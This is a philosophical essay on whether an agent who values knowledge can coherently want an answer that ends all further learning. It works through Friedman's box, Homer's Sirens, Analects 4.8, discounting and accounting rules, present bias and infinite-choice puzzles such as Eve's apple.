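# Is it coherent to want a piece of knowledge that would make further knowledge impossible?

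## What the question asks

A knowledge-ending answer is one that makes further knowledge impossible for whoever has it. There seems to be no established debate about such answers, under this name or any other, but examples appear in work on curiosity, in epistemology (the theory of knowledge), in fiction and in the theory of artificial agents. The question is whether an agent that values knowledge can coherently want such an answer, or whether the wish is self-defeating.

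*Curious to Know* (Haziza 2022) retells the plainest example, which comes from the philosopher Jane Friedman. A person is told that knowing what is inside a box will kill her immediately. She may be very curious about the contents and still not want to know them. Friedman concludes that curiosity cannot be a desire to know. Haziza thinks it can, because desires often conflict. Someone who wants a lot of chocolate but also wants to keep her calories down may say "I don't want chocolate", meaning only that her desire to limit calories is stronger. Similarly, the person with the box wants to know what is in it, but she wants to stay alive more.

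Told that way, the case is not very puzzling, because the person wants two different things and the stronger desire wins. It becomes a puzzle if we suppose that she cares only about knowledge, and that opening the box would leave her alive, with everything she knew before, but unable ever to learn anything again. Her reason for opening the box is now also her reason for keeping it shut. She values knowledge, and opening the box would give her the knowledge inside but prevent her from gaining any more.

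Getting what she wants would end her wanting, but all curiosity works like that. Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, compares it to hunger: only nourishment satisfies hunger, and only knowledge satisfies curiosity. Nobody thinks hunger is incoherent because a meal ends it. The box would also make further knowledge impossible, like a meal after which the diner could never eat again.

### Wanting an answer one does not have

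Another suspicion about the wish is that it has no definite target, because she doesn't know what the thing she wants is. Meno raises this worry in Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924) when he asks Socrates how he will look for a thing of whose nature he knows nothing, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma, which he calls captious: a man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what he is inquiring about.

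The solution is that the wish is for the answer to a question. Ilhan Inan illustrates this with a detective story in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy's *Symposium on Themes from Work of Ilhan Inan* (2016). Holmes examines Smith's body and works out that a single person murdered him. He can now form the description "the murderer of Smith" without knowing whom it refers to, and he wants to know who that is. If Jones did it, learning that Jones did it will satisfy Holmes, even though he never wanted that fact under Jones's name. To want it that way, he would first have had to think of Jones, and then he would have been asking a different question, whether Jones was the murderer.

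The person with the box is in Holmes's position. She can describe the answer as "what is in the box" and as "the thing such that, once I know it, I will learn nothing more". She can know a good deal about the answer, including what it will do to her, without knowing the answer itself.

Whitcomb and Haziza disagree about the content of curiosity. For Whitcomb, it is the question itself, just as the content of a belief is a proposition. Haziza holds that curiosity is an ordinary desire, whose content is the proposition that one come to know the answer. Their disagreement hardly matters for the box, since neither view makes the unknown fact itself part of the wish's content. Nobody can want a specific fact as something still unknown while already knowing it.

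People do sometimes keep asking a question after they know the answer, though. Whitcomb admits to checking his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, long after he knows that it works, and he treats this as inquiry gone wrong, like continuing to eat when full. Friedman has proposed a norm that someone who knows the answer to a question ought not to keep wondering about it. Archer, in *Wondering about What You Know*, argues that no such norm applies and that wondering has other functions besides moving people from ignorance to knowledge. Even if Archer is right, the point about the box still holds, because *coming* to know something requires not knowing it beforehand.

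Coming to know is a process, though, while knowing is a state, and a person can value either. Haziza defines curiosity as a desire to pass from ignorance to knowledge. Wanting to keep what one already knows is a separate desire, much as someone can want the job she already has. The distinction rarely matters, because getting knowledge and having it usually go together, but a knowledge-ending answer separates them. Someone who opens Friedman's box learns the answer but has almost no time to know it, because she dies at once. With the milder box, she keeps the answer for the rest of her life but can't learn anything else. That would leave a person who loves finding things out with one last discovery and then nothing she cares about, while a person who prizes the knowledge she already has would lose none of it.

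### What counts as ending knowledge

"Further knowledge" here means knowledge that does not simply follow from what the knower already knows. Someone who learns that a box holds a silver coin also learns that the box is not empty, that it contains metal, that it contains either a coin or a goat, and so on without end. If these counted as further knowledge, hardly any piece of knowledge could make further knowledge impossible, unless it killed the knower immediately.

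The word "simply" matters there. A student who knows the axioms of arithmetic does not thereby know all the theorems that follow from them. Finding a hard proof teaches the student something by any ordinary standard, so it counts as further knowledge, whereas "the box is not empty" does not. An idealised reasoner who draws every consequence at once could gain further knowledge only from fresh observations. The boundary is vague and depends on the knower's abilities.

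Knowledge here means knowledge of facts, not skills such as riding a bicycle. The fact must make further learning impossible for the person who knows it, though not necessarily for anyone else. It must also be the cause. A scholar who learns one last fact before being killed by a bus does not meet this condition, because the accident, rather than the fact, prevented her from learning more.

An answer can prevent further knowledge in four ways. The two boxes do so by killing or disabling the knower. In other cases, getting the answer damages the source. To find out whether a match will light, someone has to strike it, and then nobody can test that match again. This example fits the definition only loosely, because the harm comes from striking the match, whereas with the boxes it comes from knowing the answer, and because the experimenter can still learn from everything else. It becomes a full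 case only when she uses up her only source.

An answer can also leave nothing to learn. Haziza separates questions that a few examples will answer (where can one buy an Italian newspaper?) from questions that call for a complete list (who came to the party?). The broadest question of the second kind is "what are all the facts?" Someone who had the complete answer could learn nothing more, but would be missing only the prospect of learning. That loss is strange, and very different from the loss suffered by a person whose mind stops working before they have learned most of what there is to know.

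The answer can also undermine the knower's grounds for belief. Suppose a woman learns that for years a drug has been scrambling her memory and her reasoning, and that it always will. She is alive, she still has access to books, and there is plenty she doesn't know, but she no longer has any reason to trust the conclusions she draws from what she reads. Knowledge takes more than being right, since a person who guesses a coin toss correctly did not know how it would land. On most accounts, it also takes some kind of good ground for the belief, which the discovery about the drug undermines.

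### When a preference is coherent

"Wanting" the answer is too vague to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers one thing to another. For the milder box, the agent compares having the answer but learning nothing more with going without the answer but continuing to learn. A preference between these is coherent if it passes three tests.

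One sense of "coherent" is that the want fits a consistent ranking. A person's ranking is inconsistent if she prefers opening the box to a life of study, a life of study to a life of idleness, and a life of idleness to opening the box. The usual argument against such circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She brings A to a dealer and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

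The argument rests on assumptions that philosophers dispute, in particular that she would always pay something for the next swap, however much she has already paid. Choices that each look sensible can also lead somewhere awful. Warren Quinn imagined a man with an implanted device who receives $10,000 each time he turns his pain up by a negligible step. He can never turn it back down, and he may end in such agony that he would gladly give up all the money to return to zero. Still, most theorists of rational choice require a ranking without circles.

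They often also require a complete ranking, which is more than coherence needs here. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and she may be just as unable to rank the box against a lifetime of study. Her ranking is then incomplete, but not contradictory.

The preference also must not reverse just because time passes. Someone fails this condition if on Monday she prefers that the box stay shut on Friday, but on Friday she prefers to open it, having learned nothing new about it. Her change of mind would be ordinary if she had learned on Wednesday that the box would disable her for only an hour.

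Finally, it must be possible to satisfy the preference. Wanting to know the largest prime number fails this test, since there isn't one. So does wanting to know what is in the box and then carry on studying, since that knowledge would rule out learning more. Wanting some supposed knowledge-ending answers may fail too, because nobody could know them.

These tests concern only the form of a preference, so a preference can pass all of them and still be terrible to act on. A woman who would give up every future discovery to learn how many stairs an office building has is coherent as long as the building has stairs, she ranks her options consistently, and she sticks to the ranking.

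### Three readings of "all knowledge is good"

One reason to value knowledge is that it is useful. Haziza gives the example of someone who needs to refill a prescription and wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open. She wants to know this only because she wants the medicine, so her knowledge has instrumental value, the value of a means.

Intrinsic value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains it, is the value a thing has for its own sake, and it is where a chain of "and what's good about that?" comes to rest. William Frankena's long list of things that philosophers have thought good in this way includes "knowledge and true opinions of various kinds", along with pleasure, friendship, beauty, and adventure and novelty. (Some philosophers want two terms here. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, keep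 "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties and call value for its own sake "final". Below, "intrinsic" has the looser and more common sense.)

G. E. Moore tested whether a thing is intrinsically good by imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. A knowledge-ending answer comes close to isolating a piece of knowledge in this way. The answer in Friedman's box is useless to its owner, who is dead, so if she has any reason of her own to want it, she must want it for its own sake. The milder box is a less pure test, because if it contains the recipe for a medicine, she can still mix the medicine. But she can't use the answer to learn more, which is one of the most common uses of knowledge.

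Someone who says that all knowledge is good may mean any of three things. On the *each-item reading*, every piece of knowledge has some value of its own, which other things may outweigh. On the *more-is-better reading*, an outcome with more knowledge is better than one with less. On the *always-acquire reading*, the sentence expresses a rule that people should acquire every piece of knowledge they can.

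An old telephone directory shows how much these three views differ. Someone who accepts the each-item reading grants that knowing each number has some value, perhaps very little, but can still choose to do something else. On the more-is-better reading, she has to compare what she would learn from an afternoon with the directory with what she would otherwise learn in that time. If she follows the always-acquire rule, she reads the directory and then looks for another.

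The each-item reading is a claim about intrinsic value, because it gives every piece of knowledge a value of its own. The other two leave the source of the value open, and somebody could hold either of them purely because knowledge is useful. It is a separate question whether each of the three stays consistent when applied to a knowledge-ending answer. Someone who holds the more-is-better reading cannot rank anything until she has an accounting rule, a rule for adding up the value of what an agent knows over its life. She needs it to compare the years of small discoveries ahead of her if the box stays shut with the one answer she would add to what she already knows by opening it.

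## The Sirens' song: one answer against a lifetime of learning

The Sirens in Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919) offer a bargain much like the box, and their story is a good place to try out accounting rules. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus that he will soon pass their island on his way home from Troy. Anyone who approaches unaware and hears them sing never gets home to his wife and children. The Sirens sit in a meadow with a great heap of men's bones around them. Circe tells Odysseus to stop his crew's ears with wax and have them row past. If he wants to listen, they should tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go.

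Odysseus wants to listen. Circe left that up to him, but when he repeats her advice to the crew, he says she ordered him to do it. The notes in Dickinson College Commentaries connect this episode with earlier ones in which his curiosity endangered his men. For example, he insisted on exploring the island of the Cyclopes to find out what kind of people lived there.

When Odysseus's ship comes within earshot, the Sirens greet him by name. They sing that they know everything the Greeks and Trojans went through at Troy, and "all things that come to pass upon the fruitful earth". Cicero, in *De Finibus*, a dialogue about what is worth seeking for its own sake, thought sailors stopped because the Sirens claimed to know so much, and that the beauty of the singing had little to do with it. He found it unsurprising that someone who longed for wisdom might care more for it than for his homeland. In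 *The Sirens Seduced Not With Song Or Pleasure, But With The Prospect Of Knowledge*, Curtius (2018), a translator of the dialogue, says he grew up knowing only a different interpretation of the Sirens, but found Cicero's more compelling the longer he thought about it.

Cicero uses the Sirens to illustrate how much people will give up for knowledge. He says that scholars neglect their health and property for their studies, and that Archimedes was so busy drawing figures in the sand that he didn't notice the enemy had taken his city. In Homer, pleasure is also part of the song's appeal. Circe mentions only the song and the delight of hearing it, and the Sirens promise joy as well as wisdom.

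The Sirens also promise that the listener will leave. In Murray's version he "goes his way a wiser man". Cynthia Shelmerdine's more literal version, in UNCG's *Translations of the Sirens' Song*, has "having delighted and knowing more he goes on". A sailor who believes this expects to have both the song and the rest of his life, so he isn't choosing an answer that would end his learning. He is mistaken about the facts, but there may be nothing wrong with what he wants. Of those who listen, only Odysseus knows that the song is deadly, and he arranges to hear it and survive.

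It isn't clear that the knowledge kills anyone, either. Circe doesn't explain how the men died, and the obvious guess is that they stayed in the meadow until they starved. So the song is a loose example, like the match that someone has to strike to test it.

A few changes turn the story into a full case. Suppose a sailor has heard Circe's warning and believes it, but has no rope or crew. Suppose also that he cares only about knowledge, and that anyone who hears the song to the end gets the knowledge it promises but can never learn anything again. Cicero mentions a philosopher, Herillus, who held that knowledge was the chief good and that nothing else deserved to be sought for its own sake. What should a follower of Herillus do when he sees the island?

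### Hearing the Way in the morning

A saying of Confucius seems to recommend the song. In the version that the twelfth-century commentator Zhu Xi preferred, *Analects* 4.8 reads: "Having in the morning learned the Way, one could die that evening without regret." The Way, or *dao*, is the right path for a person or a society. Zhu Xi explained that someone who had heard it would live easily and die peacefully. Such a person would seem willing to give up forty years of small discoveries for one large one.

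Earlier commentators understood the line differently, and Edward Slingerland follows them in his translation, *Confucius Analects With Traditional Commentaries* (2003). In his version, Confucius could die without regret if he heard in the morning that people were putting the Way into practice. He Yan took the point to be that Confucius was nearing death and had still not heard that the world had adopted the Way. Luan Zhao added that the Way exists to save the people, so Confucius was more concerned for the world than for himself. On this reading the saying has nothing to do with the value of knowledge, because Confucius would value the adoption of the Way just as much if he never heard about it. Slingerland finds both interpretations plausible.

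Alt (2023), in *A Non-Moral Interpretation of The Original Analects of Confucius*, objects that the Chinese mentions only hearing the Way, and that Slingerland added the part about practice. But he doesn't think Zhu Xi's reading works either if the Way is a moral code. A man who had been a con artist since childhood and learned on his last day that people ought to keep their word would probably die with more regrets than before. An honest man who heard the same thing might be proud of his life and therefore sorrier to lose it. Alt suggests that Confucius meant the Way of Heaven, a subject on which one disciple complained that nobody could hear the Master's views. He translates the line as "Hear of Heaven's Way at dawn and die content at dusk." He admits that this is speculative, but it would make the line a closer parallel to the Sirens, because a disciple who had always wanted to know about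 Heaven would be getting an answer to a question.

Even then, the saying expresses something weaker than a preference for the song. In Luan Zhao's paraphrase, it would be "alright" to die that evening. Someone can think that dying tonight would be all right and still hope to wake up tomorrow. Hearing the Way doesn't cause the death in the saying, so nobody has to give up their life to hear it.

Confucius's behaviour elsewhere also strongly suggests that he thought later years mattered to someone who had found the Way. His favourite disciple, Yan Hui, lived by it and died young, and Confucius wailed that Heaven had taken him. Ivanhoe's *Death and Dying in the Analects* attributes this grief to Yan Hui's dying of an illness, rather than for a cause, before he could live out the full life that the Way lays down. Ivanhoe compares the Way to a road, which people have to walk to the end as well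 as find. A person who thinks of the Way like that has a use for the years after the morning he hears of it, though he might not call that use learning.

So 4.8 supports the sailor only on Zhu Xi's reading or Alt's, and even then only partly. It does suggest that he might want the song because a great enough answer could make everything left to learn seem trivial. If he thought so, he would value his remaining discoveries at close to zero and the choice would be easy, but it is harder if they keep their value.

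### The choice in numbers

Suppose the song is worth 100 units of whatever makes knowledge good. If the sailor rows on, he will live another 40 years and learn 5 units' worth each year. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure such units, but the example shows how the comparison depends on each number.

Rowing on is worth 5 × 40 = 200 in total, and the song is worth 100. A follower of Herillus who goes by these totals should keep rowing.

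He may not care equally about all 40 years, though. Someone who discounts the future at 10% a year treats 110 units next year as worth 100 today, so he divides each year's 5 units by 1.1 once for every year he has to wait. If the learning arrives at the end of each year, the first year's 5 units are worth about 4.5 to him now, the tenth year's about 1.9, and the fortieth year's about 0.1. The sum of all 40 is

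5 × (1 − 1.1⁻⁴⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 49.

The song is still worth 100 because he gets it immediately, so he should steer for the island. At a 10% discount rate, immortality would make almost no difference. Learning 5 units a year forever is worth 5 / 0.1 = 50, half the value of the song.

At 3% a year, the same 40 years are worth about 116, and he should row on. The two options are equal at about 3.9%. Two sailors who agree about the value of every fact could therefore make opposite choices because one is slightly more patient.

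Even a patient sailor may discount later discoveries because he might not live to make them. If he has the same chance of dying every year, before that year's learning arrives, the arithmetic has the same form as for impatience. A yearly risk of about 9% has the effect of a 10% discount rate, and the song comes out ahead once the risk is above about 3.8%. Homer's sailors faced a higher risk than that. The monster Scylla ate six of Odysseus's men soon after they passed the Sirens, and a storm drowned all the others within about two months. A sailor in that crew who knew what was coming and wanted as much knowledge as possible should have swum to the Sirens' meadow.

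### What to add up

The plain total counts everything a person learns, no matter when he learns it or how briefly he knows it. The sailor could instead count only what he still knows at the end of his life. Or he could multiply the value of each thing he knows by the number of years he knows it, so that a fact worth 5 units that he knows for 20 years counts for 100.

Suppose the song is worth 300 and kills him after a year. If he rows on instead, he learns things worth 5 units at the start of each year and forgets nothing. He then holds the first year's discoveries for 40 years, the second year's for 39, and so on down to one year for the last. On the years-held rule, that comes to

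5 × (40 + 39 + … + 1) = 5 × 820 = 4,100.

The table compares this with the original song, worth 100, and with a gentler one that ends his learning but lets him live the full 40 years. The table leaves out what he knew before he reached the island.

| Accounting rule | Rowing on | Song worth 100, held 1 year | Song worth 300, held 1 year | Song worth 300, held 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total learned | 200 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
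| Stock at the end of life | 200 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Value × years held | 4,100 | 100 | 300 | 12,000 |

The song worth 300 that kills after a year wins on the first two rules and loses badly on the third. The third rule penalizes early death, so an answer that ends further learning can still win if the listener lives long enough. If he keeps the song for 14 years, it scores 300 × 14 = 4,200 and wins. Even the song worth 100 would score 4,000 if he kept it for 40 years, only slightly less than rowing on, because he gets all of it at the beginning, whereas half of what he would learn by rowing on comes in the last 20 years.

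Counting his earlier knowledge would make the lethal song even worse under the third rule, because dying after a year would also shorten the time he has that knowledge. Under the other two rules, his earlier knowledge adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out.

So the sailor needs to know whether it matters how long he knows something. Pruss (2026), in *Lifetime epistemic value*, argues that the length of time doesn't matter for its own sake. He imagines learning the capital of Zambia just before a ten-year coma rather than just after it. He would know it for ten years longer, but the extra years seem worthless. That might be only because he wouldn't think about Zambia while unconscious, so Pruss gives a second example, in which he tells himself every morning, before he is awake enough for serious thinking, that sheep have four legs. He would actively know that fact thousands more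 times than most people do, but this doesn't seem worth the bother.

If Pruss is right, the third rule is wrong. He accepts that knowing something earlier is often useful, since it can help one find out other things or get something done. But a man who has heard the song has no further inquiries to make, so hearing it earlier isn't useful to him in that way.

He carefully chose examples in which nothing happens during the extra time, though, and he is less sure about the second than the first. A mathematician who returns to a beautiful proof every few years for most of her life may feel that those years gave her something a single afternoon with it would not have. Perhaps they gave her pleasure or a better understanding of the proof, but neither is just knowing the same thing for longer. It is hard to invent a case in which extra time alone seems to matter, which is some evidence for Pruss's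 view.

He concludes that, for an agent who never loses knowledge, the value of a lifetime's knowledge depends on what the agent comes to know, not when it learns it. He sees a parallel in formal work on belief, where a scoring rule grades an agent's probabilities by how close they are to the truth. For an agent who always updates perfectly, the lifetime score would be its score at the latest point in its life.

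This also counts against discounting future knowledge. If it doesn't matter when the sailor learns something, he has no reason to value a discovery less because it is 30 years away, except that he might not live to make it. An immortal follower of Herillus who accepted Pruss's argument would never choose a song worth 100 over learning worth 5 a year forever.

For an agent who never forgets, the first two rules always lead to the same choice, because the stock at the end is everything the agent ever learned. People do forget, so the rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the sailor loses each discovery ten years after making it. If he rows on, he learns 200 units in total but dies with only the 50 from his last ten years. If he stops, he gains a song worth 100, which he remembers until it kills him. He should therefore row on if he counts the total and stop if he counts the stock.

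Pruss thinks that neither way of counting deals properly with forgetting. If we credit people with everything they have ever known, someone who forgets something gains nothing by relearning it, and he thinks it obvious that she does gain. If we count only what people know at the end of their lives, a scholar whose memory fails in her last month scores no better than someone who never learned anything. To Pruss, a short loss in old age seems less bad than learning something early and then lacking it for the rest of one's life. But those two losses differ in how long the person had the knowledge, which his first argument said was worth nothing in itself. He calls the problem messy and leaves it there.

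The comparison is messy for the sailor too, if he is forgetful. Which choice gives him more knowledge depends on the rule he uses to measure it, so he can't settle the matter by asking that. But a disagreement over the rule is a disagreement about which life is better, and it doesn't make any particular answer incoherent. If he keeps to one rule, it gives a number to each life open to him, and if he always prefers the larger number, his preferences can't be circular.

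The preferences also stay the same as the island gets nearer. The three rules in the table add up his life as a whole, so they give the same result on every day of the voyage. A constant discount rate passes this test too. Ten years before he reaches the Sirens, a sailor who discounts at 10% values the song at about 39 and the years of learning after it at about 19. On arrival the figures are 100 and 49. Both have grown by the same factor, so the song is ahead by the same ratio throughout. Since the song could also exist, at least in the story, his preference passes all three tests of coherence. A sailor who uses the plain total and prefers to row on passes them too.

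### Changing course within earshot

A different kind of discounting does produce an incoherent preference. Suppose the sailor gives full value to anything he can have immediately and multiplies the value of everything else by 0.4, whether it is a day or 40 years away. The song is worth 100 again, and rowing on is worth 200.

The day before he reaches the island, both options are in the future. The song is worth 100 × 0.4 = 40 to him and rowing on is worth 200 × 0.4 = 80, so he firmly intends to row on. When he arrives, he can have the song now, so it is worth 100, while his years of learning are still in the future and worth 80. He turns towards the island, although he has learned nothing new about the song, himself or the life he is giving up.

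Economists call this pattern present bias. With these values, any multiplier below a half will produce the reversal, not just 0.4. A trader could also exploit it. On the day before, he would pay up to 40 units to make sure that he rows on, so the trader could sell him a rope for 10. On arrival he would pay up to 20 units to get free, so the same trader could sell him a knife for another 10. He ends up at the island, as he would have without the trader, but 20 units poorer.

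Someone who wants to row on today, but can see that he will want to stop tomorrow, can have himself tied up so that he can't stop. This works if nobody sells him a knife to cut the rope. Odysseus does the same when he has himself tied to the mast. He hears the Sirens and signals with his eyebrows for the crew to let him go, but two of his men get up and tie him tighter, as he told them to.

Homer doesn't say why Odysseus changed his mind, and present bias is only one possible explanation. Circe says that the Sirens "beguile" people, so the song may have changed what he cared about, as a drug might. He had also just heard the Sirens say that their listeners go home wiser. If he believed them over Circe, he was responding to new evidence in the ordinary way, however bad that evidence was. Tying him to the mast works in all these cases. But he is incoherent in the sense that matters here only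 if the cause was present bias, which would mean that his preference reversed just because the island got closer.

Odysseus could have passed the island just as safely with wax in his own ears. He chose the ropes because he also wanted to hear the song, and they let him hear it without dying. If a man tied to a mast can hear the whole song, he gets both the song and the next 40 years, which comes to 300 in total, or about 149 at a 10% discount rate. Either way, that beats both of the other options. Hearing the song then no longer prevents him from learning more, so he doesn't have to choose between the two.

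Odysseus may hear only part of the song while tied up. In Homer's lines, the Sirens invite him to stop his ship and listen, and they say how much they know without telling him any of it. The crew keep rowing until the singing is out of earshot. Suppose this snatch of song is worth 10. Being tied up then gives him a plain total of 210, which is still the best result. At a 10% discount rate, it gives him about 59, while stopping at the island gives him 100. A sailor who coherently prefers the song would then have no use for the ropes. They suit someone who wants to row on but doesn't trust himself to do it, or someone who can hear the full song while tied up.

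### Loving knowledge and choosing to end it

Weighing one answer against a lifetime of learning may seem to leave out whether the sailor who stops really loves knowledge. If a man says he loves his garden and then concretes it over to hold one magnificent party, we would doubt that he ever loved it. Similarly, one might think that nobody who really loved knowledge could choose never to learn anything again.

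The objection to his steering for the song has to be that loving something involves wanting to go on with it, so a lover of knowledge would accept less of it to avoid having to stop. It can't be just that he is choosing against knowledge, since he does that whichever way he steers. If the song is worth 300 units of knowledge and a lifetime of learning is worth 200, he gives up 300 to get 200 when he rows past.

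Plenty of people who love something don't treat it that way. A climber might choose one expedition to a great mountain over 30 years of walking up hills near her home, knowing the expedition will ruin her knees. Her friends may think she chose badly, but they would hardly say she doesn't care about climbing. The gardener seems different because he destroys the thing he says he loves. The sailor who hears the gentler song keeps all the knowledge he had and adds the song to it.

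Ivanhoe's account of Confucius supports the same conclusion. He quotes 4.8 to back the claim that good people must be ready to risk and even sacrifice their lives for the Way. Confucius praised Bo Yi and Shu Qi, who starved to death rather than abandon the Way, and nobody took their deaths to mean that they didn't love it enough to keep following it. Ivanhoe also cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that living forever would be tedious and meaningless. If Williams was right, even someone who loves a pursuit has a reason not to want it to go on forever.

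The two martyrs died for something that other people would carry on, and Ivanhoe notes that people were still singing their praises long afterwards. The sailor's death, however, helps nobody else to know anything, so he has to think the song is worth it for what it gives him in whatever time he has left to know it. The martyrs show that a person can love a good and choose to stop taking part in it, which is all the reply needs, but not that the sailor's reason for stopping is as good as theirs.

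The objection does apply to someone who cares about finding things out and not about having the knowledge afterwards. If she stopped for the song, she would give up 40 years of finding things out for one very good afternoon of it, even though she values the 40 years more. A follower of Herillus who wants to *have* knowledge can steer for the island without contradicting himself, if the song contains enough knowledge.

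## Keeping the knowledge-ending answer for last

The sailor has to choose as soon as his ship reaches the island. The woman with the milder box is under less pressure if she can keep it and open it whenever she likes. Opening it will still end her learning, so the obvious plan is to learn everything else first.

The plan works if the list of other things to learn is finite. Suppose there are only three, worth 25, 12.5 and 6.25 units, and the answer in the box is worth 10. If she opens the box immediately, she gets 10. If she learns the other three things first, there is nothing left for the answer to prevent, and she gets all 53.75 units.

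Saving the answer for last works only if she lives long enough to learn it and if the right measure is the plain total of what she knows. If the measure also counts how long she knows each thing, the answer counts for less the longer she waits.

### A list that never ends

Now suppose that she is immortal and learns one new thing a year, and that there is always another, worth half as much as the one before. The values run 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on. The first n of them add up to 50 − 50/2ⁿ, which gets closer and closer to 50 without reaching it. If she opens the box after n items, she adds 10 to that and gets

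60 − 50/2ⁿ.

Her total is 10 if she opens the box at once, 35 after one item, 47.5 after two and 53.75 after three. Whichever year she chooses, the year after would be better. But if she puts it off forever, she never gets the answer and her total is 50, which is less than she would get by opening the box after three or more items.

So she has no best plan, because her plans can get as close as she likes to 60 but none of them reaches it. If she makes every one of the choices, she gets 50. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this kind of gap a discontinuity at infinity, where an infinite series of choices that each look sensible leads to a result worth much less than the values the choices were approaching.

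The problem depends on her pace as well as on the list being infinite. If she could learn the first item in a minute, the second in half a minute, the third in a quarter of a minute and so on, she would have learned them all after two minutes. She could then open the box and get the full 60. If she learns one item a year, there is no year by which she has learned them all.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a simpler case that the philosopher John Pollock described in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, so anyone who always waits for a better year never drinks it. That person loses more than the woman does, because she has the 50 units she learned while waiting.

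### Eve's apple and the missing rope

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, tell a story about Donald Trump in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts, and when he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

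Arntzenius and colleagues think he goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The woman makes the same mistake if she thinks every year, "One more, and then I'll open it." Once she has learned three things, waiting is worthwhile only if she will open the box later.

Predicting her own behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because she can't both predict herself correctly and make the best choice every year. If she is going to open the box in year 20, it must be because she expects that otherwise she would never open it. But if she waited until year 21, she would be in the same position and would open it then for the same reason, so she should wait in year 20 after all. The same argument applies to every other year, which suggests that she will never open it. But if she will never open it, she should open it today.

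Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a puzzle in which the person doesn't make Trump's mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. Most of all she wants to stay, and after that she wants to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she should take the first piece whatever else she does. If she takes only finitely many others, she can take one more and still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and might as well have the extra apple. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

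Eve's case is harsher than the case of the box, because another piece of apple always leaves her better off if her choices about the other pieces stay the same. The woman with the box is worse off for waiting another year if she never opens it, at least after the third item.

Suppose first that Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues say that Satan's argument then fails, and they contrast her with someone choosing among finitely many outfits. If his green trousers improve every outfit, he should wear them, because the best outfit must include them. Eve has no best selection, so the fact that a piece would improve any selection doesn't oblige her to take it.

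They can offer only vague advice on how many items she should take, namely a very large finite number. They give the same advice to someone whom God lets choose any finite lifespan, provided that the value of a life approaches a ceiling as it gets longer. If the value rises without limit, there is no ceiling to get close to, and one can say only that a longer life is a better choice than a shorter one. The woman's total has a ceiling of 60, and after 20 items she is within 0.00005 of it, so the advice works well for her and it hardly matters whether she picks 20 or 30.

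If Eve has to decide about one piece at a time, she needs some way to bind herself. She could announce that she will take a million pieces and stop, but after the millionth she will have the same reason to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues accept the uncomfortable conclusion that if Eve is sure that what she does now won't affect what she does later, rationality requires her to take every piece. They think she is still rational but lacks a useful ability, which is to bind herself. Ropes are a familiar help for people like Ulysses, who expect the Sirens to distort what they value, but Eve needs a way to bind herself even though her values never change. The woman could use a timer that opens the box in front of her in year 20.

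### Replies

The main reply comes from Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He thinks we should reject the "Binding Principle", his name for the idea that a bad result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it happens only to people who can't bind themselves. In his version of the story, the whole apple is worth 1 unit to Eve, and losing the Garden makes her 10 units worse off. If she follows standard decision theory, she ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken nothing, even though she can see the result coming.

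Meacham also mentions a silly rule under which people should choose the best option if they can bind themselves and the worst if they can't. Nobody would excuse that rule because it harms only people who can't bind themselves. Meacham thinks a defender could add a caveat to exclude it, so it isn't his reason for rejecting the principle, but it does show that the excuse doesn't work in general. Eve's inability to bind herself explains how she loses the Garden, but it is less clear that it excuses the theory under which she should take the next piece.

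When no option is best, Meacham suggests allowing any option within a tiny margin of the ceiling or, if there is no ceiling, any above some huge number. The woman may then open the box after 20 items even though 21 would be slightly better. The size of the margin is arbitrary, but some arbitrariness seems hard to avoid, since any year she picks has a better one after it.

White (2017) argues that we should judge the choices of Warren Quinn's man, who turns up his own pain for money, by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted any of them. This standard sensibly counts against a woman who never opens the box, because every reasonable plan includes opening it at some point. It is less helpful in year 20, when stopping and going on for another year each fit some reasonable plan. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly object that, because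 people make decisions one at a time, a rule that judges only whole sequences of choices can't move anyone to act.

Pollock later rejected the idea that an agent should look for the best plan. In *Against Optimality*, a 2006 paper about planning by robots such as planetary rovers, he argued that an agent may be able to keep finding better plans without limit, and that it should act on a good plan and replace it whenever it finds a better one. He distinguished this from satisficing, which means settling for any plan that reaches a set threshold, because a satisficer stays content with the original plan even after discovering a better one.

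That is reasonable advice for a rover, which needs time to find better plans and has to move before the sandstorm arrives. It would be terrible advice for an immortal with a box, because she can always find a better plan without effort by adding a year to the one she has. If she followed Pollock's rule strictly, she would never open the box. The satisficer would do better because she doesn't switch plans.

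### What a small risk of death does

Nobody has infinitely many decisions to make, and Crooked Timber's *Paradoxes and infinity* questions whether such puzzles have the practical lessons that Arntzenius and colleagues draw from them. In the case of the box, the woman has a best plan if she is mortal.

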